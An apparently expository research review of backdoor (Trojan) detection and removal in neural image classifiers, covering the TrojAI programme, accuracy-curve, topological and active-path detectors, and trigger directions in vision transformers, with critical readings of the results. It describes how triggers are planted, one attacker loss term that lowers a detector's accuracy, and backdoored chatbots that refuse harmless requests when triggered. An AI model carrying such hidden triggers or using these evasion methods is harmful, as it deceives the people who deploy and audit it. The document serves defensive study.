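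For example, suppose the target class is 1, $\delta_w$ is 1, and two neurons with positive weights respond to the trigger with activations of 4 and 0.5. Their weights change in proportion to 4 − 1 = 3 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the first weight grows and the second shrinks towards zero. Without robust training, both would grow. Robust training thus removes features that respond weakly to the trigger, and raising $\delta_w$ removes more of them.

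The proof doesn't show that only a few features remain. If 50 neurons responded to the trigger with an activation of 4, all 50 weights would grow. The number of neurons that respond strongly depends on the earlier layers, and the proof treats their output as fixed even though training changes those layers too. The proof also covers only two classes. With more classes, each neuron has a separate weight to every class, and a trigger can work partly by lowering the scores of the other classes.

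A larger problem is that the derivation doesn't depend on the feature being a trigger. Every step would still hold if the sticker were a cat's whiskers and the label were "cat", so a clean network trained to withstand small changes should also drop its weak features. The theorem is a reason to expect concentration in robustly trained networks generally, but not to expect more of it in Trojaned networks than in clean ones.

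The theorem also doesn't explain why ghost neurons respond to clean images. In the theorem, a feature's attribution is its weight in the last layer, but in the experiments, attributions also depend on how active the neuron is. The claim that clean images reveal the trigger's neurons is based only on observation.

### How well the curves detect Trojans

Most of the test networks came from TrojAI, a research programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started in 2019. The programme ran in rounds, each with its own set of networks, and teams competed to build detectors for the Trojaned ones. In Rounds 1 to 3, the networks classified artificial traffic signs on road backgrounds, and half of them were Trojaned. Round 1 used coloured polygons as triggers. Round 2 added photo filters, which alter the whole image, and increased the number of network designs from 3 to 23.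 Round 3 kept this variety and added adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them.

Sikka and colleagues also trained a set of 810 handwritten-digit classifiers, half of them Trojaned, and called the set Triggered-MNIST. They kept a Trojaned classifier only if it gave the attacker's label for at least 90% of triggered images.

A defender doesn't know the target class, so the SRI detector takes the accuracy curves for all classes. It is a neural network trained on the curves of networks known to be Trojaned or clean. The researchers measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random Trojaned network a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

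| Test set | Networks | SRI | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered-MNIST | 810 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI Round 1 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI Round 2 | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI Round 3 | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The paper's abstract reports consistent gains of 10% over earlier methods, but the only clear gain over Cassandra is in Round 2. Elsewhere the two methods score within 0.02 of each other, and Cassandra is slightly ahead on the digits.

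Sikka and colleagues think Cassandra failed in Round 2 because its universal perturbations could not locate the shortcut among so many network designs and two kinds of trigger. They suggest that adversarial training made the shortcut easier to find this way in Round 3. Another possible explanation is "natural triggers", which Reese and colleagues describe in TrojAI's final report as strong ordinary features that can force a class. They report that these are common in networks without adversarial training, such as those in Round 2. A search for perturbations would find these features in clean networks too, so clean and Trojaned networks would look more alike. This can't be the whole explanation, since Cassandra did well in Round 1, apparently also without adversarial training.

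Round 3 is also a rough check on the theorem. If robustness concentrated triggers more than other features, SRI's detector should have done better on adversarially trained networks, but its AUC was slightly lower than in Round 2. This fits better with the idea that robust training concentrates all features alike, although the rounds may differ in other ways.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the older methods. Cassandra's code was not public, so Sikka and colleagues wrote their own version, replacing its search with a faster one and using one type of perturbation instead of two. They gave each network a Neural Cleanse score of 1 if the test flagged a class and 0 if it did not. Because these scores are binary, the AUC equals the accuracy when there are equal numbers of Trojaned and clean networks. Their 0.50 for Neural Cleanse in Round 1 is therefore directly comparable with the 74.0%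 that Zhang and colleagues reported for it on the same round.

Such a large gap between two runs of the same method probably reflects how each group set it up. Results on digits also vary. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, found that Neural Cleanse detected anomalies in only about 18% of the Trojaned digit classifiers they generated. Round 1 was difficult for Neural Cleanse in any case, because the networks had only five classes, too few to judge reliably which one is unusual.

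SRI's own scores are good evidence that the curves contain information about Trojans, at least on the digits and in Round 1. They are weaker evidence for ghost neurons, because the detector can learn from any regular difference between the curves, not only a sudden collapse in accuracy.

### When the detector fails

To find out which Trojans were hard to detect, Sikka and colleagues split the Round 2 networks by how the attacker had made them:

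| Property of the Trojan | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon trigger | 0.83 |
| Filter trigger | 0.65 |
| One source class | 0.55 |
| Two source classes | 0.63 |
| All source classes | 0.95 |
| Poisoning rate of at least 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Poisoning rate below 0.29 | 0.62 |

The number of source classes affects detection most. Detection is as good as on the digits when the trigger works on images of every class, but barely better than guessing when the trigger works on only one. Sikka and colleagues say that the shortcut becomes more visible as the attacker poisons more classes, but this could happen in two ways.

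A trigger that affects only some classes may need a different shortcut from one that affects every class. To turn every class into "truck", the trigger must add enough to the truck score to overcome any other class's lead, and one neuron with a large weight to truck can do this. If the trigger should affect cats but not dogs, a neuron that only detects the trigger is not enough, because it would also push dogs towards "truck". The network has to combine evidence of the trigger with evidence of a cat, which may take more neurons.

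Alternatively, the shortcut may be just as concentrated but harder to find from clean images. A single neuron could respond only when a cat and the trigger appear together. Exciting it would still change predictions across all classes, but it would barely activate on clean images, so its attribution would be low and the method would excite other neurons first. An AUC of 0.55 is consistent with both a shortcut spread over many neurons and a concentrated one that the ranking missed. Deleting neurons chosen by their response to real triggered images could have shown which explanation was right.

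Sikka and colleagues argue that filters are harder to localise in the network because they spread over the whole image. That is plausible, but a trigger can cover every pixel and still activate a single neuron, such as one that responds to an orange tint. Their AUC of 0.95 for all source classes also suggests that filters need not be hard to detect. If half the Trojaned networks in that group used filters and had an AUC of 0.65, the group's AUC could be no higher than about 0.83, even with perfect detection of the polygons. Unless filters were rare in the group, the detector must have found most of them.

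A higher poisoning rate may concentrate the trigger in fewer neurons, or it may only make the network respond to the trigger more strongly. The second explanation is at least as likely, because Karra and colleagues found that the poisoning rate affected whether training embedded a Trojan at all.

### What TrojAI found in later rounds

In Round 11 of TrojAI, in 2022, Reese and colleagues analysed 96 detectors from six teams and found that filters were easier to detect than polygons, the reverse of what SRI had found two years earlier. Accuracy on Trojaned networks fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers were filters. The networks and detectors had both changed a great deal since SRI's study, so neither result shows that one kind of trigger always leaves a more concentrated shortcut.

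The evidence on poisoning rates is also unclear. Reese and colleagues analyzed 14 detectors in Round 4 and found that detection became harder as the share of training images containing the trigger rose, but their summary of the same round lists lower shares among the difficult cases.

SRI got better results when it returned to searching for triggers. Its trigger-search detectors reached AUCs of 0.88 in Round 2 and 0.91 in Round 3, compared with 0.75 and 0.72 for the accuracy curves. The test networks may have differed, but the gap is large. Reese and colleagues consider trigger search arguably the most successful approach in the programme, particularly as networks grew.

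Reese and colleagues are more cautious about attribution. In one later round, a Boston University team used it to find Trojaned detectors of malicious PDF files with an AUC of up to 0.99. But integrated gradients, the other measure in SRI's study, adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, such as a blank image, to the real one, and the results can depend heavily on which reference is used. Reese and colleagues also warn that attribution may not suit tasks such as finding objects in a scene, where triggers usually don't stand out.

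The detectors that SRI's team submitted for Round 4 did well on that round but generalised poorly to Rounds 2 and 3. This was avoidable, since another team's Round 4 detectors performed well on Round 2 and reasonably well on Round 3. Still, a detector that responded to a shortcut common to all Trojans should have needed less adjustment for each new set of networks.

The other main approach in TrojAI looks for signs of a Trojan in the weights alone, and it is directly relevant to SRI's theorem. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that a Trojan leaves a detectable mark in the final classification layer. Its detector needs no images and found every Trojaned network in several datasets common in Trojan research. Reese and colleagues describe such a mark for triggers that work on every class. The target class has unusually many positive weights, so its weights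 add up to much more than those of other classes.

They attribute this to the wider range of features the target class has to accept. An ordinary class needs to respond only to its own features, but the network must choose the target class whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. This fits SRI's best result, 0.95 for Trojans that affect all classes. The large sum does not confirm that a few neurons carry the trigger, because it can come from a few very large weights or from many slightly raised ones.

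## Correlations between early and late layers: the topological study, 2021

SRI's accuracy curves cover only the end of the network and don't show how the trigger's signal gets there from the pixels. Zheng and colleagues looked for the shortcut across the whole network by recording which neurons are active together. Following the neuroscience saying "neurons that fire together, wire together", they treated two neurons with strongly correlated activations as connected.

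### From correlations to loops

The method runs a set of images through the network and records every neuron's activation on each image. For each pair of neurons $i$ and $j$, it computes the correlation $\rho_{ij}$, which is 1 if their activations rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. It then converts this to a distance:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \rho_{ij}$$

In the examples that Zheng and colleagues timed, each network contributed 1,496 neurons, which gives about 1.1 million pairwise distances. To compare networks, they summarised these distances with persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points by tracking how the points connect as a distance threshold rises. Two neurons are linked once the distance between them is no more than the threshold, and the method fills in the triangle between any three neurons that are all linked to one another.

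As links appear, they merge separate groups of neurons, called components. A component's death time is the threshold at which it merges into another. Links also form loops. A loop is born when its last link appears and dies when triangles fill it. Its persistence is the difference between those two thresholds.

Suppose four neurons form a ring. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.6 and diagonally opposite neurons have a correlation of 0.3, so the distances, which are one minus the correlation, are 0.4 and 0.7. At a threshold of 0.4, the four links between neighbours appear and close the ring. No triangle is complete, because every triangle includes a diagonal. At 0.7, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the ring. The loop is born at 0.4, dies at 0.7 and has a persistence of 0.3.

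A long-lived loop therefore needs strong correlations around the ring and weak ones across it. If all six correlations were 0.6, the triangles would fill the ring as soon as it closed. Neurons that all respond only to the same thing form a tight cluster rather than a loop.

### Clean and Trojaned ResNets

Zheng and colleagues trained 70 ResNet18 networks, each with 18 layers, on clean handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained another 70 on a poisoned version of the dataset, in which images of one digit were labeled as another digit and had a trigger, a small white mark shaped like a reversed λ, in a random corner. They then gave all 140 networks a mixture of clean and triggered images.

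Two measures separated the groups, both at the 99% significance level. In Trojaned networks, components had a lower average death time and the most persistent loop lasted longer. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) singles out the death times as particularly good at telling the groups apart. Zheng and colleagues conclude from them that neurons in Trojaned networks are more correlated on average. But the death times cover only the links that merge components, which for 1,496 neurons means 1,495 of the 1.1 million pairs. *Detection of Trojan Attacks to Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, 2021), a set of slides by one of the study's authors, notes that the measure does not check every link.

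Zheng and colleagues traced the most persistent loops and found that those in Trojaned networks often contained a link between an early layer and a late one, which the study calls a "short cut". Loops in clean networks hardly ever did. Zheng and colleagues reason that early neurons can recognise a small, local trigger and that the final prediction depends heavily on it, so some late neurons should correlate strongly with some early ones. They compare this to a reflex arc, the nerve circuit behind an automatic reaction.

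The body of the 2021 topological study presents the short cut as a hypothesis, but the abstract presents it as an observation. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues write that the study "revealed" a short cut, without adding a new test.

In a supplement to the paper, Zheng and colleagues report how long the links are, counting the layers each one crosses and using only triggered images. The 1,000 component-merging links they selected in each network were longer on average in Trojaned networks (p < 0.001). The longest link in each of the 500 most persistent loops also tended to be longer in Trojaned networks, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.017), and only about 10 of the 70 Trojaned networks had clearly long ones. The attack worked on the others too, so a Trojan can't require a long link of this kind. Zheng and colleagues do not know what set the 10 apart.

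The algorithm also partly determines which links a loop contains. Many loops can surround the same hole, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their program picks one of them. The program used the same procedure on clean and Trojaned networks, so the choice of loop probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups, but it makes any single drawing of a short cut less reliable.

### What the two theorems cover

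Zheng and colleagues also proved that a clean and a Trojaned network can have different loops. The proof uses artificial data in which a point's horizontal position determines its class and the trigger moves the point upwards. In the poisoned data, the points moved upwards carry the opposite label. The networks have two hidden layers of four neurons, and each neuron is either on or off.

The clean network in the proof ignores height. Its eight neurons fall into two sets of exact copies, which form no loop. The Trojaned network has to combine height with horizontal position. Using the standard Pearson correlation, its weights produce one loop of eight neurons, born at a distance of about 0.42 and filled at about 1.33. (Distances above 1 come from negative correlations.)

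When that loop is born, all eight of its links run along ordinary weights between neighbouring layers, so the example has a long-lived loop without a shortcut that skips layers. The proof also does not establish that clean and Trojaned networks must differ. A clean network could have the same hidden layers as the Trojaned one and use different output weights to ignore height. Its hidden neurons would then form the same loop. Zheng and colleagues intended the example only to show that a difference is possible, and say that it need not resemble real Trojaned data.

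Their other theorem concerns sampling. A correlation measured on too few images could be an accident, and so could a loop. The theorem gives a number of images, $n$, that is enough to prevent this:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{16R^6}{r^4\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{Nm^2}{\delta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of networks, $m$ is the largest number of neurons in any of them, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the births and deaths, and $\delta$ is the chance that some network exceeds that error. $R$ and $r$ are bounds on the quantities used to compute the correlations. If both are 1, 140 networks of 1,496 neurons need about 36,000 images for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

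The theorem assumes that the images are independent samples. With enough images, a difference between the loops measured in two networks reflects a real difference in their correlations. The theorem does not show what caused the correlations.

### Detection results

A defender normally has no triggered images, so Zheng and colleagues built their detector to work from a few clean ones. They made many copies of each image, changed one pixel or small patch in each copy, and computed the correlations from the copies. They then trained a small neural network to recognise Trojaned networks from 12 summary numbers, such as the average death time and the maximum persistence.

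The researchers tested the detector on five sets of their own networks and on two network designs from TrojAI Round 1. The five sets use MNIST or CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they also ran Neural Cleanse and a simpler detector that used the correlations without looking for loops.

| Test set | Neural Cleanse AUC | Plain correlations AUC | Topological AUC |
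|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR10, DenseNet121 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet, labels unchanged | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojAI Round 1, ResNet | 0.56 | not reported | 0.87 |
| TrojAI Round 1, DenseNet | 0.42 | not reported | 0.69 |

The topological detector did well on the first four sets, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.97. Each test was repeated five times but used only about 25 networks. On TrojAI, the detector scored 0.87 for ResNets, close to SRI's 0.89 on the round as a whole, but only 0.69 for DenseNets.

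Zheng and colleagues argue that the correlation matrix alone can't reveal the shortcut, because their topological detector outperformed a simpler one based on plain correlations. But the simpler detector reduced the whole matrix to eight numbers, so a better summary might have matched the topological detector's performance. The two detectors did equally well on the fifth set, where the attacker leaves the labels of the poisoned images unchanged.

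None of these scores measures a link between early and late layers. The detector's 12 numbers describe when components and loops appear and disappear, but not which layers the neurons belong to.

Long-lived loops are not specific to Trojans either. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, applied the same construction to "unlearnable" datasets, whose owners add faint patterns to the images so that a network learns the patterns instead of the content. They trained 70 ResNet18s on each of six such datasets, and for all six the average persistence of the loops differed significantly from that of 70 clean networks.

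The study also examined networks that predict facial attributes and rely partly on the person's gender. For blond hair, the five most persistent loops averaged 0.138 after ordinary training and 0.088 after training designed to reduce the bias. The average was higher after ordinary training for all ten attributes studied, though only slightly for "young" (0.095 against 0.089).

Dolatabadi and colleagues take this as evidence that all kinds of shortcut learning produce a common pattern. That may be right, but the less biased networks were trained with a different method, which could itself have changed the correlations. They also describe a shortcut as an unusually direct path from input to output, then look for it in neurons that are active together, so they too infer a path from correlations.

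### Correlation and route

That inference is doubtful because two neurons that respond to the same thing can be correlated however the signal reaches them. Suppose an early neuron and a late one vary independently on clean images, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger adds 4 to both. If a fifth of the images carry the trigger, it adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 4² = 2.56 to the variance of each neuron, and the correlation over all the images is 2.56/3.56, or about 0.72. The correlation would be the same whether the signal jumped straight to the late neuron or passed through every layer in between.

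Any successful Trojan attack should produce stronger correlations between early and late layers on mixed images, whether or not there is a direct route between them. The trigger has to affect early neurons to enter the network and late neurons to change the prediction. In a clean network, the late neurons don't have to respond to it.

A shared response to the trigger would by itself produce a cluster, so the long-lived loops need a little more explanation. The trigger might make an early neuron correlate with a late one, while ordinary features of the digits make the other pairs around the loop correlate. That would produce a loop with a long link, but it would still not identify the route.

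In the first of two results that don't depend on mixing clean and triggered images, Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison of the 140 networks using the altered clean images from their detector. The death times and persistence still differed significantly, so the difference can't come only from the presence of the full trigger in some images and not others. But changing a pixel in a corner might still weakly excite the neurons that respond to the trigger. They also didn't measure how many layers the links crossed in this repeat, so it supports a difference in correlations but not the existence of a shortcut.

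The other result comes from measuring link lengths on triggered images alone. In the example above, the trigger would add 4 to both neurons on every image, and their correlation would fall back to 0. This makes the longer links in Trojaned networks harder to dismiss. But the response to the trigger can still vary with the corner it occupies, and that variation could pass from layer to layer. The choice of correlation measure also matters. Pearson correlation, which the preprint gives as an example, first subtracts each neuron's average activation. The published formula also allows measures that skip this step, and these would count two neurons as similar just because both were strongly active on every triggered image.

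*TED++* (2025) describes a detection method that checks which class's images an input image most resembles at each layer of the network. Triggered images start close to the ordinary classes and move towards the target class in deeper layers. This suggests that the trigger's influence on the predicted class builds up from layer to layer, although a few early neurons could respond to the trigger without changing the image's overall representation much.

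To establish a route, researchers have to change something along it and see whether the late neurons or the prediction change. Later studies did this by intervening on activations. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead changed weights in a much smaller network that classified records of network traffic as benign or malicious. It had three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The trigger was a value of 66 for a packet's maximum time-to-live, a counter that limits how far the packet can travel. In the clean data, this value was always between 62 and 64.

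A neuron with an activation of 0 passes nothing on, so for any one record only the weights between active neurons affect the result. Høyheim and colleagues call a chain of such weights from an input to the output an active path. They compared the paths commonly active for triggered records with those commonly active for clean ones, then deleted weights on the triggered paths that connected the time-to-live value to the first hidden layer. This raised the share of malicious records with the trigger that the network recognised from 5.19% to 90.91%. Its accuracy on malicious records without the trigger barely changed, falling from 91.34% to 90.91%.

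The deletion shows that the Trojan depended on those weights, which a correlation could not show. It tells us less about the rest of the route, because cutting an input off at the first layer blocks its signal wherever it would have gone next. But the network has no skip connections, so the trigger's signal had to pass through all three hidden layers, and the Trojan still worked on nearly 95% of malicious records.

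## A single direction that switches the Trojan on and off: vision transformers, 2026

Høyheim and colleagues blocked a Trojan's signal where it entered the network. Researchers can also intervene deeper in the network by changing its activations, but they first need to know how those activations represent the trigger. In 2022, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* proposed that triggered images lie close to a flat surface in feature space. Karayalçin and colleagues tested a simpler form of this idea in March 2026. They found one direction in a Trojaned network's activations that represents the trigger, and they could switch the Trojan on or off by changing the activations along that direction.

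### A flat surface in feature space

The 2022 proposal began with plots from ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR10 photographs and Trojaned by six kinds of attack. For each network, the researchers chose the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the Trojan. They plotted the combined activation of these neurons against two axes that capture the main differences between clean images. Most triggered images had a similar combined activation, wherever they fell on those two axes.

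Suppose a layer has three neurons and the trigger always sets the third to 4. Three triggered images might have the activations (5, 1, 4), (2, 3, 4) and (0, 6, 4). They have little in common except the 4, which places them all on one flat plane. In a space with more dimensions, such a surface is a hyperplane. The paper describes it as the set of activations $\mathbf{a}$ for which

$$\mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{t}$$

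Here $\mathbf{m}$ is a mask that selects the Trojan neurons, $\mathbf{t}$ contains the values the trigger gives them, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The equation does not constrain the other neurons, so the photograph's content can vary without moving the image off the surface.

The plots are weak evidence on their own, because the researchers chose the neurons for their importance to the Trojan. Better evidence comes from FeatureRE, a detector that looks for the surface without being given the trigger. It trains a small network to alter clean images slightly while searching for a mask that covers at most about 5% of the feature space. The altered images must all produce nearly the same activations inside the mask. FeatureRE then copies those activations into the features of clean images, and reports a Trojan if the model assigns more than 80% of those images to one class.

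FeatureRE classified 93% of networks correctly on average, using ten clean images per class. Its advantage was largest on an attack that generates a different trigger for every image, where its accuracy was 95%, compared with 58% for the best of four earlier trigger searches. Those searches look for one fixed pattern of pixels, which this attack doesn't have.

The researchers also reversed the sign of every activation inside the mask. Average attack success fell from 96.76% to 0.26% and clean accuracy barely changed, so the Trojans depended on those neurons. In a test on one attack, they limited the mask to 1% of the feature space. The model still classified 57.75% of triggered images as the target class, so that Trojan evidently used more neurons than the mask covered.

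An attacker can make the surface harder to find. The researchers added a term to the training loss that discouraged the trigger's features from staying independent of the others, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The attack still succeeded on 93.67% of images, although clean accuracy dropped from 94.34% to 87.36%. They conclude that a successful attack leads to this independence in the last convolutional layer. That seems too strong, because their result suggests that a Trojan can work without the independence, though with lower clean accuracy.

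### The trigger direction

Karayalçin and colleagues assumed they knew the trigger, so they did not need to search for it. They studied vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers called a token. The network adds one more token, the class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. In each layer, attention passes information between tokens, and skip connections add the layer's results to each token's existing values. The network computes the logits from the class token after the last layer.

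To find the trigger direction at layer $l$, the researchers ran clean images $x_k$ and triggered versions $x'_k$ of the same images through the network, and averaged the differences in activations:

$$\mathbf{v}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{a}_l(x'_k)-\mathbf{a}_l(x_k)\big), \qquad \mathbf{r}_l = \frac{\mathbf{v}_l}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_l\rVert}$$

The second formula scales the average to a length of 1. Both versions of a photograph show the same cat or truck, so most of what is specific to that photograph cancels out. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines its backdoor direction the same way, using only images the network classifies correctly.

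Describing the trigger's effect as a direction is slightly different from describing it as a surface. With a surface, the trigger sets the Trojan neurons to fixed values, whereas with a direction, it adds roughly the same amount to their activations on every image. Suppose a Trojan neuron has an activation of 0 on one clean image and 1 on another. Adding the trigger would change both activations to 4 under the surface description, but to 4 and 5 under the direction description. Either change can be enough to make the network predict the target class.

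Once they had the direction, the researchers could intervene in three ways:

1. Add it to the activations of clean images. If it carries the Trojan, the network should choose the target class with no trigger in the picture.
2. Subtract it from the activations of triggered images, which should undo the attack.
3. Remove it from the weights, so that the network can no longer write anything along it.

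The third method changes the output projections, which are the matrices of weights through which a layer adds its results to the tokens. For each such matrix $W$, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \mathbf{r}\,\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf{T}}W$$

The product $\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf{T}}W$ measures how much each column of $W$ points along $\mathbf{r}$, and the formula removes exactly that much. Since $\mathbf{r}$ has length 1, $\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{r} = 1$, so $\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf{T}}W_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{r}^{\mathsf{T}}W - \mathbf{r}^{\mathsf{T}}W = 0$. Changing the weights is more drastic than subtraction, which takes a fixed amount from the images the researchers choose. The weight change affects every image, including clean ones, and removes whatever the layer would have written in that direction.

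### Adding the direction

The networks came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of Trojaned models. They classified images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes respectively. Attackers had poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images. Across 33 models, adding the direction at all tokens made the networks classify an average of 93.7% of clean images as the target class.

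This is direct causal evidence, but how strong it is depends on the layer. The first step of a vision transformer turns pixels into tokens by weighted sums, so adding the average difference to all the tokens at that point is almost the same as pasting the trigger into the picture. Suppose the trigger is a white patch of brightness 255, and the pixels it covers have an average brightness of 120. The average difference is 135, and adding it to a pixel of brightness 100 gives 235, which is nearly white. Success at this layer would show little about how the network represents the trigger. Adding the direction in a later layer, or only at the class token, is a better test.

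*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), a study of similar experiments on language models, recommends comparing any such direction with random and control directions. It also found that the effect depended heavily on the layer and the strength of the change. Karayalçin and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions. The omission probably matters little here, because a random change would be unlikely to make the model assign nearly all images to one particular class out of 100 or 200.

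A comparison with an ordinary class direction would be more informative. In a clean network, the average difference between photographs of trucks and of everything else also gives a direction, and adding enough of it to a picture of a cat should make the network classify it as a truck. Both a trigger direction and an ordinary class direction can therefore force the target class.

### Removing it from the weights

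Removing the direction from the weights cut average attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. Attack success fell below 1% in most models, so most of the remaining 6.7% comes from a few models where removal worked poorly. Together, the two experiments show that adding the direction is enough to produce the target class and that the trigger normally depends on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often show only the first of these and then write as if they had shown both.

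The clearest failure was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. This trigger is a second picture, laid faintly over the whole image. The study's results for CIFAR-100 networks with 5% poisoning show how different it was from the rest:

| Trigger | Attack success, before and after | Triggered images given their true class, after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 78.7% → 0.0% | 80.7% | 81.5% → 81.8% |
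| Blended picture | 99.5% → 53.9% | 22.8% | 82.5% → 81.9% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 75.8% → 0.0% | 69.8% | 71.4% → 70.9% |
| Faint noise that varies by image (SSBA) | 98.0% → 0.1% | 73.6% | 82.3% → 82.8% |
| Reduced colour depth (BPP) | 98.2% → 0.0% | 64.0% | 71.9% → 71.7% |
| Patch designed to excite chosen neurons (TrojanNN) | 99.7% → 0.0% | 55.7% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

More than half of the images with the blended trigger were still classified as the target class. For this Trojan, at least, a single averaged direction doesn't capture a good part of how the trigger changes the prediction. The trigger may use several directions or affect different images in different ways, and an average would miss much of either.

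The table also shows that stopping the attack does not always restore the right answer. Across the 33 models, the repaired networks classified only 64.7% of triggered images correctly, about 17 percentage points below their accuracy on clean images. One likely reason is that the trigger is still in the image, where it can hide or distort part of the object. It may also disturb activations in other directions, which the repair doesn't change. The gap was about one point for the small patch and for warping, but 26 points for the TrojanNN patch. With the first two triggers, the ordinary evidence for the true class survived almost intact, as the cat's logit did in the three-class example, but apparently much less of it survived with the TrojanNN patch.

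### What else the direction contains

The repaired networks kept nearly all their clean accuracy, which suggests that ordinary classification hardly uses the trigger direction. But average accuracy can obscure a large drop in a single class. On CIFAR-100, each class makes up 1% of the test images, so a network could misclassify every image in one class and lose at most one percentage point of overall accuracy.

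Some of the networks came close to doing this. The study also reports precision and recall for one class, evidently the target class. Recall is the share of that class's images that the network recognises, and precision is the share of the images it assigns to the class that belong there.

| Trigger, CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning | Recall, before and after | Precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|
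| Small patch (BadNets) | 91% → 70% | 57.6% → 97.2% |
| Blended picture | 92% → 81% | 90.2% → 89.0% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 75% → 14% | 47.5% → 93.3% |
| Faint noise (SSBA) | 89% → 74% | 49.7% → 100% |
| Reduced colour depth (BPP) | 73% → 38% | 94.8% → 100% |
| Designed patch (TrojanNN) | 90% → 0% | 85.7% → 0% |

In the repaired TrojanNN network, recall on clean images of the target class fell to zero. Its attack success of 0.0% is therefore weak evidence that it no longer detects the trigger, since it may still detect the trigger but be unable to predict the target class. In the WaNet network, recall fell by 61 points, which by itself would lower overall accuracy by 0.61 points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.5 points, so the target class accounts for all of the drop.

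This can happen because the average difference between triggered and clean activations includes everything that the trigger changes by that layer. In early layers, this may be little more than the detection of the trigger. In later layers, it can also include the features that the network normally uses to recognise the target class, if the trigger raises those too.

Suppose a late layer has one neuron that responds to the trigger and another that responds to any evidence of a truck. On average, the trigger raises the first by 3 and the second by 4, so the direction is (3, 4) scaled to a length of 1, or (0.6, 0.8). A clean photograph of a truck has activations of (0, 5). Its component along the direction is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and removing that component leaves (0, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, 1.8). The repair has cut the evidence for a real truck from 5 to 1.8, although the photograph had no trigger.

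The damage varied. On Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning, removing the direction of a TrojanNN trigger lowered recall only from 92% to 88%, while attack success fell from 99.8% to 0.8%. On CIFAR10, forgetting one class would lower clean accuracy by about 10 points, and the study found no drop of that size. In these networks, the trigger direction must have been mostly separate from what the network needs to recognise the target class.

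Precision gives some new evidence that trigger features can be active on clean inputs. Before the repair, the SSBA network correctly assigned 89 clean images to the target class and wrongly assigned 90 others to it. Afterwards it made no wrong assignments and still recognised 74 of the 89. With the small patch, wrong assignments fell from 67 to 2. If the repair had just made the network less likely to choose the target class in general, it would have removed correct answers in a similar proportion. More likely, some clean images had partly activated the trigger's features, enough to change the answer.

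The same mixing occurs in language models. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, made a similar change to the weights of Trojaned chatbots, some of which refused harmless requests whenever the trigger was present. In those chatbots, they found that the averaged difference "largely measures refusal", because the triggered replies were refusals and the others were not. They therefore recalculated both averages over the same reply and varied only the trigger in the request. Image classifiers don't write a reply that researchers could hold fixed, so separating the two parts of the direction is harder.

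Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction can control a network's behaviour while combining several concepts. The transformer experiments establish such control for most of the triggers, but they don't establish that the network has a single internal variable meaning "the trigger is present". The loss of recall is evidence against such a variable in at least some networks.

### Where the direction appears

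Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the experiment layer by layer, adding the direction either to all tokens or only to the class token. The comparison shows whether the trigger's signal is still confined to the tokens of the image squares or has reached the class token, from which the transformer computes its logits. When adding the direction to the class token alone starts to work, later layers can use it there to choose the target class.

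The direction reached the class token in earlier layers with WaNet, SSBA and BPP, which change the whole picture slightly, than with fixed patterns. The researchers think this is because each token can detect such a change separately. A slight warp affects nearly every square of the image, so the network doesn't need to locate the trigger or combine evidence from several squares. Detecting a fixed pattern depends more on position, which they think takes more layers.

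This account is plausible, and the same attack generally behaved similarly across datasets and poisoning rates. But the experiment measures when the signal becomes useful at the class token, which may be later than when the network first detects the trigger. A token that covers a white patch could respond to it in the first layer and pass the signal to the class token much later.

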